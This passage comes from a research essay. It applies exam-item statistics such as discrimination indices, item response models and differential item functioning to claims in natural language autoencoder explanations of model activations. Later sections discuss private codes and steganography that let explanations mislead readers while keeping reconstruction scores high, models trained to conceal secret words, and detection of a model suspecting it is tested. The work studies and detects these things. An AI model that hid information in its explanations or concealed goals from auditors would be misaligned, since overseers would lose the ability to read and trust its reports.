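M₁ is the mean rest score of the candidates that the claim fits (3.33), M₀ is the mean for the others (0.80), *s* is the standard deviation of all the rest scores (1.39), and *p* is the share of candidates that the claim fits (3/8). The correlation is 0.88, but it would be 0.93 if the total included the claim itself. The difference would be negligible on an exam with a hundred questions, but most explanations contain only a handful of claims.

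A claim that is true of every candidate has no item-rest correlation, because the claim never varies and there are no candidates from which to compute M₀. Software typically returns an error or a blank cell. Analysts should record such claims as "true of all candidates", because if they drop the blanks, they will lose the filler claims they were looking for.

Claims that are true of almost every candidate are more misleading. If a claim fitted the first seven candidates above and failed only for the eighth, its correlation would be fairly high, at 0.48. The remark about the unfinished phrase could get such a correlation if a single recipe happened to end with a complete sentence. Printing the number of exceptions next to each correlation makes such cases easy to spot.

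### The slope of an item

A third approach fits a curve to the answers. The two-parameter logistic model, which Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, develops in detail, gives the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The number *a* is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The Rasch model from the earlier section is the special case in which every item has the same slope. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces the two-parameter model to Lord's 1952 work, which used a very similar curve.

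Birnbaum gives evidence that slopes differ. On five English-language tests with a sample of 3,805 people, the average correlation between item and test score ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. The correlations within each test varied at least five times as much as chance would explain.

The model also shows how much an item helps to measure ability at each level. This is the item's information:

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

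As Newsom (2025) explains, the information of a whole test is the sum of its items' information, and it determines how precise the result is. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. Where half the test-takers succeed, an item with a slope of 2 has an information of 1 and an item with a slope of 1 has 0.25, so four of the weaker items are needed to replace the stronger one. Where 95 percent succeed, the steeper item's information is only 0.19. An item with a slope of zero has zero information at every ability level and, in Birnbaum's terms, does not indicate the ability at all.

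Activations have no general ability, so θ has to stand for one known fact. Let it be 1 for texts about Korean history and 0 for all others, and let P be the chance that the verbalizer asserts the claim. The slope is then the logarithm of an odds ratio. For type A, the odds of assertion are 24 to 10 when the claim is true and 6 to 60 when it is false:

a = ln((24/10) / (6/60)) = ln 24 = 3.18

For type B, the odds are 9 to 1 in both cases, so the slope is ln 1, or 0. The odds ratio is the same whichever way one splits the table, but it doesn't show how common the fact is. In the suspected-test example, the slope is 4.39, steeper than for type A, although 92 percent of the reports are wrong.

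Birnbaum also shows that, when the model holds, adding up the slopes of the items a test-taker answered correctly gives a score that contains all the information the answers carry about ability. If two items have a slope of 100 and two have a slope of 1, the first two determine the order of the test-takers and the others only break ties. A reader choosing between candidate activations could likewise weight each matching claim by its slope, and filler would then count for nothing. However, the result assumes that answers are independent once ability is fixed. This is doubtful for claims from one explanation, so repeated claims would still count too much.

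For multiple-choice tests, Säuberli and colleagues use a version with a third number, the chance that a very weak student guesses correctly. Verbalizers similarly make some claims at a steady rate whatever the activation contains. That rate would be about 9 percent for type A and 90 percent for type B.

Researchers now apply these statistics to AI benchmarks on a large scale. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark questions. The paper argues that average scores hide faulty questions, and that finding them requires the answers to individual questions. It also notes that difficulty and discrimination computed directly from the answers require few assumptions, whereas fitted statistical models often assume that a single ability drives all the answers.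 This is a good reason to start with D and simple correlations for claims too.

Item statistics don't always carry over from one group of test-takers to another. Säuberli and colleagues gave 18 language models exam questions that students had already answered. On the set with the best agreement, the correlation between a model's confidence in the correct answer and the share of students who got it right was only 0.32 to 0.56. They advise against using the models in place of students to try out exams. Similarly, researchers should measure a claim type's discrimination again for each new verbalizer.

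### When the other claims are the wrong yardstick

The item-rest correlation measures each claim against the rest of the explanation. Claims that repeat the main theme therefore score higher, and a correct claim unrelated to the others scores lower, which is a serious problem for activation explanations.

A constructed example shows how bad this can get. An explanation of a passage from a Korean chronicle makes five claims. Four describe the theme and are all true of the same texts. The fifth says the text mentions King Jungjong, which is true only of the described passage. The seven other candidates are three court chronicles and four unrelated texts. In one version of the example, the theme claims are true of the passage and the three other chronicles. In the other version, those three chronicles are Japanese and the verbalizer has mistaken the passage for a Japanese chronicle, so the theme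 claims are true only of those three.

The table compares the item-rest correlation with a D whose outside criterion is which candidate passage the explanation really describes. This D is the claim's score on that passage (1 if true, 0 if false) minus the share of the other seven candidates that the claim fits.

| Claim | Theme correct: item-rest | Theme correct: outside D | Theme wrong: item-rest | Theme wrong: outside D |
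|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four theme claims | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Mentions King Jungjong | 0.38 | 1.00 | −0.29 | 1.00 |

The four theme claims always agree with each other, so they score almost equally well on the item-rest correlation whether they are right or wrong. The claim about the king is the only one that singles out the passage, and it has the lowest correlation in both cases. An analyst who followed the examiner's rule of removing the lowest-scoring item would delete the best claim in the explanation.

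The earlier example with ten candidates gives a similar result. The true claim about Joseon records and the false Sillok claim, which fits only another chronicle, both have an item-rest correlation of 0.67. With the outside criterion, the Joseon claim has a D of 0.89 and the Sillok claim has a D of −0.11.

*Item Discrimination Indices* warns of a milder form of this problem in exams, where an item with very high discrimination may merely repeat what other items measure. One remedy is to score discrimination and redundancy together, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* when they built a test of how well language models give emotional support. They accepted a new scoring dimension only if it raised the product of four quantities: how well the test separated models, how stable its scores were, how well it carried over to new scenarios,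 and how little its dimensions overlapped. Because the quantities are multiplied, a gain in one cannot make up for another falling to zero. The test grew from 7 to 11 dimensions while its score for non-overlap rose from 0.32 to 0.43.

Claims can be scored in sequence by how many of the remaining candidates each one rules out. When the theme is correct, the first theme claim cuts eight candidates to four, which is worth one bit. The other three theme claims restate it and add nothing. The claim about the king then cuts four candidates to one, which is worth two bits. These scores depend on the order, since the king claim would be worth three bits if it came first, and the theme claims would then add nothing. In any order, the four theme claims together are worth at most one bit.

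An outside criterion is better whenever one is available, and in experiments one nearly always is, because researchers know which activation they gave to the verbalizer. Gordon compared three criteria on 240 true-false and 60 multiple-choice exam questions: high versus low scorers on the same test, students before versus after a course, and experts versus novices. No two of the three resulting indices shared more than 45 percent of their variance (a correlation of at most 0.67), so the choice of criterion strongly affected which questions looked good.

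Outside groups are also useful for claims that nobody can check against a text, such as the claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The item-rest correlation would show whether this claim tends to appear with others, such as one saying the prompt is artificial, but they may all restate a single impression. Comparing how often the claim appears for test transcripts and for ordinary ones avoids this problem, much as an examiner compares experts with novices. A positive D would still not show that the model suspects a test.

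Some valuable claims have no discrimination within a sample. Gordon cites the educational researchers Popham and Husek, who argued that a question can be very good even if everyone answers it correctly, for example when its purpose is to confirm that a class has learned something. Similarly, an auditor might find the same claim about a hidden goal in the explanation of every activation from one model. The claim can't distinguish those activations, but it may be the most important finding of the audit. Explaining activations from a second model would show whether the verbalizer makes the claim regardless of the model.

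### What a negative value means

When weak students do better on an exam question than strong ones, something is usually wrong with the question or the answer key. If a claim shows the same pattern, the truth column is the first thing to check, because a judge may have misread an ambiguous claim.

If the truth column is right, a negative D means that the claim is true more often when the explanation omits it. Such a claim misleads a reader who takes it at face value, but it still carries information, whereas a claim with a D of zero is filler. If the verbalizer mentioned Korean history for exactly the 70 activations where it now doesn't, D would be −0.66 and the claim would still carry 0.29 bits. Someone who had seen the table could treat each mention as evidence against the claim.

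Training for reconstruction does nothing to prevent reversed claims, as Denamganaï proves with a relabelling argument. In the argument, a fixed, reversible rule swaps words in everything a trained verbalizer writes, for instance exchanging "Joseon" and "Goryeo", and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads the text. Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the fraction of variance explained. But among texts about the two dynasties, both claims now have negative discrimination for an ordinary reader. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words on this scale, which is unlikely because training starts from ordinary English.

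In a candidate table, a negative item-rest correlation can mean that the claim is good and the rest of the explanation is wrong, whereas in an exam it usually means that the item is flawed. The claim about King Jungjong had a value of −0.29 for this reason. A specific claim with a negative value is therefore worth checking before anyone discards it.

### The result depends on the comparison activations

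D depends on who takes the exam. Tristan Lopez shows in *The Item Discrimination Index* that D is low when the sample covers a narrow range of ability or when the test is far too easy or too hard for the people in the sample. Lopez concludes that D values describe the samples and not the items.

For claims the dependence is easy to write down. If a claim is true of the described activation, and μ is the share of comparison activations that it also fits, then:

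D = 1 − μ

A claim about Korean history has a D of 0.99 when compared against randomly chosen web texts, of which perhaps one in a hundred is about Korea, and a D of 0 when compared against other passages from the same chronicle. A claim can get nearly full credit against random texts just by naming the theme, but against close matches it gets credit only for details that the matches don't share. Both scores are equally correct, but random texts suit an auditor who wants to sort thousands of activations by topic, while close matches suit one who wants to know which person in a conversation lied.

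Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring discrimination for single claims in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each of four original models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's, gave the difference to an NLA's verbalizer, and counted how often the explanations named the secret word.

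They also counted how often each word appeared in the explanations for the other models, because a high count alone would not have been convincing. Most secret words appeared much more often for their own model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared frequently for all of them. An auditor who saw only the explanations for the model hiding "book" would have thought the method worked very well, when much of that success came from the verbalizer's tendency to produce the word for every model.

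Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLA further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven secret words left out of this training, the Qwen2.5-7B explanations named the correct word 35.8 percent of the time on average, up from 9.2 percent. The rates for wrong words stayed mostly below 2 percent, so D was roughly 0.34 after training. These low rates rule out the possibility that the NLA had merely learned to mention everyday nouns more often. For Gemma-3-12B, the correct-word rate rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

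In the same study, Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave NLA explanations to an agent, a language model whose task was to work out what harmful advice another model had learned to give. The explanations typically opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Such labels appeared in nearly every explanation, while the harmful subject appeared only in some, and the agent mistook this filler for the main signal. Its conclusions scored an average of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.18 when it worked from an Activation Oracle's answers and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The agent might have done better if it had been shown only the claims whose frequency differed from their frequency for an unaltered model.

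Training leaves such labels in place, although it quickly removed the sentence about Carthage. After the supervised stage, that sentence appeared in every explanation, so its presence carried zero bits and its correlation with anything was undefined.

In a second experiment, the same researchers made the filler harder to remove by having Claude weave a love of Carthage into the starting descriptions themselves. One described a list as having momentum "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9 percent within 100 training steps and to 0.6 percent within 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations still contained the name, and neither showed any affection for it. One of them referred to Carthage College, which suggests that the word again depended on the text.

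Unlike the Carthage sentence, genre labels vary across the web texts used for training. "Blog-style article" separates a blog post from a court ruling, so it helps the reconstructor and survives training. It becomes filler only when an auditor applies the NLA to a set of activations that all receive a similar label. Training can at best remove claims that are constant across the training data, and an auditor will usually compare a different set of activations.

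### Close matches in practice

Lek and colleagues' test with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" measures discrimination against close matches. Lek and colleagues call the result hard-negative separation:

S = log( p(y | z) / p(y | z′) )

Here *y* is the correct answer to a question about the source text, *z* is the explanation of that text, and *z′* is the explanation of its partner. Each pair consists of a text from one of 12 classification datasets and a partner with similar wording, and has a question whose correct answer differs between the two texts. A language model chose between the two answers, seeing them in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option.

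After the supervised stage, the separation was about 0.6 to 1.1 nats (natural-logarithm units). It rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the right explanation typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the partner's explanation did. After those steps, the ratio was typically about three to eleven. The explanations therefore came to contain more than the topic that both texts share.

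As an earlier section described, most of the increase came from the harm done by the partner's explanation, but the logarithmic scale exaggerates this. With two options and no explanation, the judge was at chance. The right explanation can raise the probability from 50 percent to at most 100, a gain of 0.69 nats, while the wrong one can lower it towards zero, where the loss in nats has no limit. If the right explanation raises the probability to 80 percent and the partner's lowers it to 20, the changes in probability are equal, but the gain is 0.47 nats and the loss is 0.92. Much of the imbalance in the reported scores is therefore what we would expect if explanations simply became clearer about their own texts.

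Separation and factual support can also change independently. Lek and colleagues found that their alternative method, Flow-NLA, separated close matches nearly as well as the standard method late in training. Flow-NLA also had a smaller share of unsupported claims among those assessed for all three models. For Gemma-3-12B, the share was 60.8 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for the standard method. Many of the standard method's false claims apparently did little to help tell similar texts apart.

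Denamganaï's lineups change the comparison while keeping the explanation and the reader the same. The reader again has to pick the true account of a conversation, and the wrong accounts either describe other conversations or are rivals, copies of the true account with one or two details changed. The lineup score is the share of wrong accounts that the true one beats, with ties counting as half:

| Wrong accounts in the lineup | Score with the right explanation | Score with another conversation's explanation |
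|---|---|---|
| Accounts of other conversations | 0.857 | About 0.5 |
| Rivals with one or two details changed | 0.615 | 0.563 |

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is a floor, the score achievable from the wording of the accounts alone. The right explanation closes about 12% of the gap between this floor and a perfect score, (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), which is the score of 12 out of 100 mentioned earlier.

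The scores are easier to understand as hit rates. The reader names one account, and if it names a wrong one, the true account loses to that one and ties with the other seven. With eight wrong accounts, a score of 0.857 therefore means that the reader found the right conversation about 75 percent of the time. A score of 0.615 would mean about 32 percent if every lineup had eight wrong accounts, compared with 22 percent for an unrelated explanation. Many lineups had fewer, so the 32 and 22 percent figures are only approximate.

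Other ways of reading the activation didn't do much better. Denamganaï also used the reconstructor to turn the explanation and each account into vectors, then compared the vectors. This closed 18 percent of the distance, but only 2 percent when the true account was reworded, so the comparison had mostly measured similarity in wording. For Gemma-3-12B, an Activation Oracle's answer to a general request for a description closed 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for the NLA's explanation. The logit lens, which lists the words a middle layer already points to, closed at most 7 percent for either model.

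Denamganaï warns against treating the two kinds of lineup as easy and hard versions of one test. Only the rivals test whether a reader can tell true accounts from false ones. An account written for another conversation may also be true of this one. If both users asked for help with a cover letter, for example, a reader can reject the other account and find the right source without detecting anything false.

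These results seem less favourable than those of Lek and colleagues, although both studies used the same language model as the reader. The comparison texts probably explain much of the difference. Two natural texts with similar wording still differ in many ways, any of which may help the reader answer the question. A rival differs from the true account in only one or two details, and the activation, taken from the end of a whole conversation, may no longer contain those details.

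Matched comparisons can even test a claim about why a model did something. Denamganaï asked Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and matched each case where the hint changed the answer with a control where the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model had chosen without help. Both transcripts contain a hint naming a letter, followed by that letter as the model's answer, but in the control the hint didn't cause the answer.

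A linear probe could find the difference in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. No method that used the explanations closed more than 8 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

In this design, hints that changed the answer always pointed to wrong options, while the controls mostly pointed to right ones, so a reader who knew the answers would have scored 0.82 on one of the two question sets without learning anything about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored a subset in which every hint pointed to a wrong option. More generally, comparison activations need to match on everything except the fact the claim is about.

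### From whole explanations to single claims

Both the separation score and the lineups evaluate whole explanations, so a good result doesn't show which claim produced it. Adapting them to test individual claims takes only small changes, though nobody appears to have tried it.

For Lek and colleagues' score, the judge can receive one claim *c* instead of the explanation, and then the corresponding claim *c′* from the partner's explanation:

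S(c) = log( p(y | c) / p(y | c′) )

Suppose both explanations say that someone lent a book, and each also names the lender. The judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 after reading either explanation's claim about the loan, so that claim scores log 1, or 0. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after reading "Alice is the lender" and 0.1 after reading "Bob is the lender", the lender claim scores log 9, or about 2.2 nats. When the partner's explanation has no corresponding claim, the judge can answer without one, but this makes the score smaller, so researchers should report such cases separately.

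Some claims make little sense alone. Researchers can test these by comparing the judge's answers when it sees the full explanation and when it sees the explanation without the claim. As with reconstruction scores, a repeated claim will seem uninformative unless researchers delete every version of it at once.

Each lineup concerns a single aspect of the conversation, so lineups are already partly divided up. Most methods that did not read the transcript gained significantly only for the kind of exchange and for what the assistant did. To go further, researchers could write rivals that change only what a particular claim is about. A claim about the Joseon dynasty would be compared with accounts that name other dynasties, and a claim about the king with accounts that name other kings. Denamganaï points out that asking whether a claim is true is the same as choosing between the claim and its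 negation, so a lineup of two is enough and no threshold is needed.

This version needs the floor, because filler would otherwise score very well. Suppose a reader sees the claim "the last phrase is unfinished" and two accounts, one saying the phrase is unfinished and the other saying it is complete. The reader will choose correctly nearly every time the claim is true. But the corresponding claim from another explanation will usually be the same sentence, so the reader will do just as well with it. If the score is 0.95 with either, the gain over the floor is zero. Replacing the claim about the king would lower the reader's score, because another explanation would usually name a different king or none.

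## Differential item functioning: does the claim work the same way for different readers and texts?

A claim's discrimination is specific to the reader and texts used to measure it. A different reconstructor may get no information from the same wording, and a claim type that works for encyclopedia articles may fail for court rulings. Examiners test for a similar problem, called differential item functioning (DIF), in which a question suits one group of students better than another. The same test is also a good way to look for private codes.

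### DIF and impact

The Educational Testing Service's *A DIF Primer* (2003) defines differential item functioning (DIF) as a difference in how people from different groups perform on a question when they have about the same knowledge and skill. A group that has studied less will do worse on nearly every question, so an examiner can't learn anything about one question from that group's lower score on it. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call an overall gap of this kind "impact" and stress "the need to compare the comparable".

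To apply this to explanations, let a case be one explanation read by one reconstructor. The item is a type of claim, such as where a story is set. The answer is whether that claim is grounded for that reconstructor, and the matching score is the number of other claims in the explanation that are grounded for the same reconstructor.

Suppose the place claim is grounded in 20 percent of low-scoring cases and 80 percent of high-scoring ones for both reconstructors. Each reconstructor has 100 cases, of which 80 are high-scoring for the first and 20 for the second. The claim is then grounded in 68 of the first reconstructor's cases and 32 of the second's. This gap of 36 percentage points is all impact, because it disappears when we compare cases with the same score.

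### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, apply a method for combining several two-by-two tables into one odds ratio. The analyst sorts cases into strata by matching score and makes one table per stratum:

α = Σ(a·d / n) / Σ(b·c / n)

*a* and *b* are the numbers of grounded and ungrounded cases for the reference group, *c* and *d* are the same counts for the focal group, and *n* is the total number of cases in the stratum. The focal group is the one the item may disadvantage.

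In a constructed example, an analyst collects explanations that name the wrong place for a story. The analyst gives 100 to a co-trained reconstructor (the reference group) and 100 to an independent one (the focal group). The matching score is the number of grounded true claims in each explanation.

| Matching score | Co-trained: grounded | Co-trained: not grounded | Independent: grounded | Independent: not grounded |
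|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

The numerator is 30 × 40 / 100 + 45 × 25 / 100, or 23.25. The denominator is 20 × 10 / 100 + 5 × 25 / 100, or 3.25. The odds ratio is therefore 7.15, which means that at equal scores, the odds that the false place claim is grounded are about seven times as high for the co-trained reconstructor.

ETS converts the odds ratio to its delta scale:

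Δ = −2.35 × ln α

This gives −4.6, where the minus sign means the item works against the focal group. *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page in the manual for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, lists the ETS classes with their limits in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio).

| Class | Minimum size | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|
| A: negligible | – | Meets neither of the conditions below |
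| B: slight to moderate | 0.43 logits (about 1 delta unit) | Differs from 0 at the 5 percent level |
| C: moderate to large | 0.64 logits (about 1.5 delta units) | Exceeds 0.43 logits at the 5 percent level |

The place claim has a DIF of 1.97 logits with a standard error of 0.35. This is well above the class C threshold of roughly 0.43 plus two standard errors, or 1.13 logits.

Dorans and Holland report that ETS uses the Mantel-Haenszel method to detect DIF and standardization to describe it, in percentage points, which are easier to picture than logits. Standardization averages the difference in percentages across the strata, weighting each stratum by its number of focal cases. Here the independent reconstructor is 40 percentage points lower in both strata (20 against 60 percent, and 50 against 90), so the average is also 40 points.

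### When the gap depends on the score

The Mantel-Haenszel method assumes that the odds ratio is about the same in every stratum. If it isn't, opposite gaps can cancel. Suppose a claim is grounded for the co-trained reconstructor in 25 of 50 cases in each stratum, and for the independent one in 15 of 50 low-scoring cases and 35 of 50 high-scoring ones. The odds ratios are 2.33 and 0.43, which combine to exactly 1. The claim is therefore assigned to class A, even though the results for the two reconstructors differ in both strata.

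Logistic regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers applied to DIF in 1990, can detect this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the claim is grounded, *s* is the matching score (0 for low and 1 for high) and *g* is the group (1 for co-trained and 0 for independent). If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, the gap in logits between the groups is the same at every score, which is called uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap depends on the score, which is called non-uniform DIF.

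For the false place claim, β₂ is 1.79, and β₃ is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.71, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. For the claim whose gaps cancelled, β₃ is −1.69 with a standard error of 0.59. With thousands of cases, even a trivial β₂ or β₃ will be statistically significant, so effect size should count too, as it does in the ETS classes.

### Language models as test-takers

DIF can be very common when the test-takers are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares benchmark questions in English with the same questions in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3 percent of the tested questions showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34 to 63 percent across ten languages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average was 31.8 percent, and Swahili reached 69 percent. The mean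 shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, about twice the minimum for class C. Among flagged questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points.

A model may be worse at Swahili overall, so analysts correct for such shifts with anchor items, questions they assume to be free of DIF. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares each model's Chinese and English answers to the same question, but avoids calling the differences DIF because the analysis doesn't adjust for an underlying trait. Using the same model in both languages doesn't remove the need for this adjustment, since the model's overall level may change with the language.

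If translation can change how a mathematics problem works as a test item, a claim's discrimination index measured on English texts may well not hold for Korean ones. Nobody seems to have checked this for activation explanations.

### Groups to compare

The matching score has to capture what the groups should have in common, so it differs with the comparison.

| Groups | What a flagged claim would mean | What to match on |
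|---|---|---|
| Co-trained and independent reconstructors | The reconstruction depends on a use of words that outsiders don't share, possibly a private code | Number of true claims in the explanation that are grounded |
| Judges from different model families | The claim is ambiguous, or one family is lenient towards its wording | Accuracy on planted claims |
| Human and model readers | People and models understand the claim differently | Accuracy on other claims with a checked answer |
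| Languages or genres of source text | The verbalizer makes the claim more readily for one kind of text | Whether the claim is true of the text, and how accurate the other claims are |

In the last row, the answer is whether the explanation asserts the claim. If explanations mention Korean history for most encyclopedia articles about it but for only a few such news reports, an auditor should interpret a missing mention differently in the two genres.

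Denamganaï compared judges from two model families because Qwen2.5-7B had written the accounts the judges chose between, and a model may favour its own text. Qwen2.5-7B closed 51.5 percent of the gap to a perfect score when finding the right conversation, and DeepSeek closed 73.3 percent. With one or two details altered, they closed 11.2 and 12.0 percent. This is decent evidence that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't generally prefer its own text, but it doesn't rule out DIF, because a judge can be lenient towards one type of claim and strict towards another. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* warns that DIF in opposite directions can cancel over a whole test.

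High agreement between people and models can hide DIF too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to grade whether explanations showed Claude suspecting that it was being tested. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model grader on 97 percent, or all but about six. The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". If 12 of the 186 explanations only described format and all six disagreements were among them, the grader would have matched the human grades on just half of these hard cases, which is no better than chance.

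### Why a reconstruction score cannot reveal a private code

Comparing reconstructors matters most because of Denamganaï's relabelling argument, which the previous section illustrated with the names of two dynasties. A reversible rule that swaps words in everything the verbalizer writes changes no reconstruction score, provided the reconstructor undoes it before reading. With σ for the rule and σ⁻¹ for undoing it:

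ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = ĥ(*z*)

For every NLA that is easy to read, there could be another with the same score that misleads its readers, however high that score is. If the second NLA used a random rule over all possible texts, its explanations would be no more useful to an ordinary reader than text about something else.

The proof covers only texts that the verbalizer wrote, but the same reasoning extends to some edits. Suppose the rule swaps "forest" and "market", so the explanation of a story set in a forest says it is set at a market. If an editor changes "market" to "forest", the co-trained reconstructor undoes the swap in both versions, so the score drops exactly as it would have for the honest pair, and the false claim looks grounded. An independent reconstructor takes both words literally, so its score rises when the editor puts in the right place. Changing the reader can therefore expose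 a rule that neither the score nor the flip test would reveal.

The argument does not establish how often training produces such misleading pairs, and Denamganaï allows that, among the NLAs people actually train, those with better reconstruction may also be more readable.

### Dingeto's reconstructor swap

Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic stories, three with the story template and two with the marketplace template. When codes appeared in a slot (a detail that the template fills in), the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

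Dingeto then replaced the co-trained reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. This has the structure of a DIF test: the two reconstructors are the groups, the code slots are the items being tested, and the true claims are a check on whether the reconstructors are otherwise comparable. Even comparing the lowest co-trained share (0.53) with the highest independent one (0.23) gives an odds ratio of 3.8 and a delta of −3.1, twice the minimum size for class C.

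A reconstructor that was merely worse at reading would respond less to all claims, so grounding would fall for true claims as well as false ones, which would be impact. If grounding drops only for false claims, the obvious explanation is that the independent reconstructor takes words literally. If Mia is in a forest, "market" and any other wrong place are about equally bad for a literal reader, so replacing one with the other doesn't make its reconstruction worse. The replacement makes the reconstruction worse only if the reconstructor has learned to treat "market" as a sign for something else.

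A weak reader could produce the same pattern, because a claim counts as grounded only if flipping it lowers the score by enough to pass a threshold. In Dingeto's printed examples, flipping a false claim that carried a code lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, and flipping a true claim about a retrained target model lowered it by 0.32 or 0.33. A reader that responded a third as strongly to every claim would still pass the 0.05 threshold on the true claims but fail it on the codes. These examples come from different target models, so they only illustrate the problem. Comparing true and false claims that had equally large drops before the swap would show whether a weak reader explains the pattern.

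Two other results make a weak reader unlikely. On target models trained with RECAP, the independent reconstructor's overall score was only about 0.003 lower than the co-trained one's, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 lower in the standard runs. A generally poor reader should have scored noticeably lower in both. Dingeto also trained an independent reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence frames and a different order of details, which shared only the words for the details with the original descriptions. It gave the same pattern to within about 0.05 across three training runs, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing was not the cause.

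No codes appeared in any RECAP run. Dingeto had expected that keeping only some details readable would push the codes into the other slots, but keeping even one detail readable prevented them entirely. The reason is unknown, and that test used only one scenario and one seed.

These results come from a toy setting in which the target model has eight layers and every story fits one of a few templates. On the larger Pythia-160M, without RECAP, 48 percent of the words the verbalizer stated were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, but only 6 percent were true. This looks like a private code, but a wrong word can also help the reconstructor because it is close in meaning to the right one. Dingeto measured grounding on Pythia-160M only with the co-trained reconstructor, and distinguishing these two explanations would require swapping in a different one.

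### Mixed signs in full-size autoencoders

Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between two released NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each reconstructor read both NLAs' explanations and had to rank a true account of a conversation above altered copies. Its score is the percentage of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. The table shows the co-trained reconstructor's score minus the outside one's, in percentage points. The last column gives the results when the true account was reworded. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from Denamganaï's figures.

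| Explanations from | Co-trained advantage, original account | Co-trained advantage, reworded account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen NLA | −0.3 (−7.4 to 6.8) | −5.3 (−18.3 to 8.4) |
| Gemma NLA | +12.2 (4.5 to 19.9) | −18.0 (−31.9 to −4.8) |
| Average | +6.0 | −11.7 |

Co-training gave no advantage for Qwen, but Denamganaï concludes that the Gemma pair shares conventions that an outsider misses. Gemma's result may reflect impact rather than DIF, because its reconstructor comes from the larger model and may just be the better reader. That would raise the co-trained advantage in the Gemma row and lower it in the Qwen row. Averaging the rows cancels this difference if it is the same for both sets of explanations, and leaves an advantage of about 6 points with the original wording. With reworded explanations, however, the advantage reverses, because Gemma's own reconstructor did worse with the right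 explanation than with an unrelated one. Denamganaï has no explanation for this reversal, which we would not expect if the pair shared a stable private code.

The swap also scores whole explanations, so it could easily miss a code in one type of claim. Its firmest result is that codes are not the main reason explanations fail to separate true accounts from altered ones. Both NLAs fail at this, but only one shows any sign of a shared convention.

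Tests that reword the explanations give mostly similar evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking text. Paraphrasing, reordering or translating the explanations caused small losses. These losses did not grow during training, though they should have if the verbalizer were gradually learning to hide information in its phrasing. Summarizing the explanations in two or three sentences caused a much larger loss, which may have grown late in training. But a summary also removes legitimate information, so they don't count this as clear evidence of hidden messages.

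They expect that enough further training would produce steganography. In some early runs without the supervised first stage, the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up.

Denamganaï predicted a private dialect before running a similar test, but mostly failed to find one. An outside model rewrote explanations from the Qwen NLA for 60 conversations. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent of the distance to the reconstruction for a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 percent, so Denamganaï infers that any shared convention concerns word order. But word order also carries ordinary meaning, as the difference between "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" shows.

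Which model wrote the new wording still had a small effect. When the amount of changed wording was equal, the outside model's paraphrases did more damage than substitutions that the verbalizer rated as likely (p = 0.041). About 5 percent of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them. The outside model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which the NLA was built, so a less closely related model might have caused more damage.

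These rewording tests are not well suited to finding the codes in Dingeto's stories, which use ordinary words with false content. A French translation would turn "market" into "marché", but a reconstructor that had learned to treat a market as a sign for something else could probably still do so. A code in which the wrong king stands for the right dynasty would probably survive translation too. Rewording can find information hidden in phrasing, but finding information hidden in false content requires an independent reconstructor and a check of which claims are true. No published study seems to have combined the two, claim by claim, on a full-size NLA.

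### How the test can go wrong

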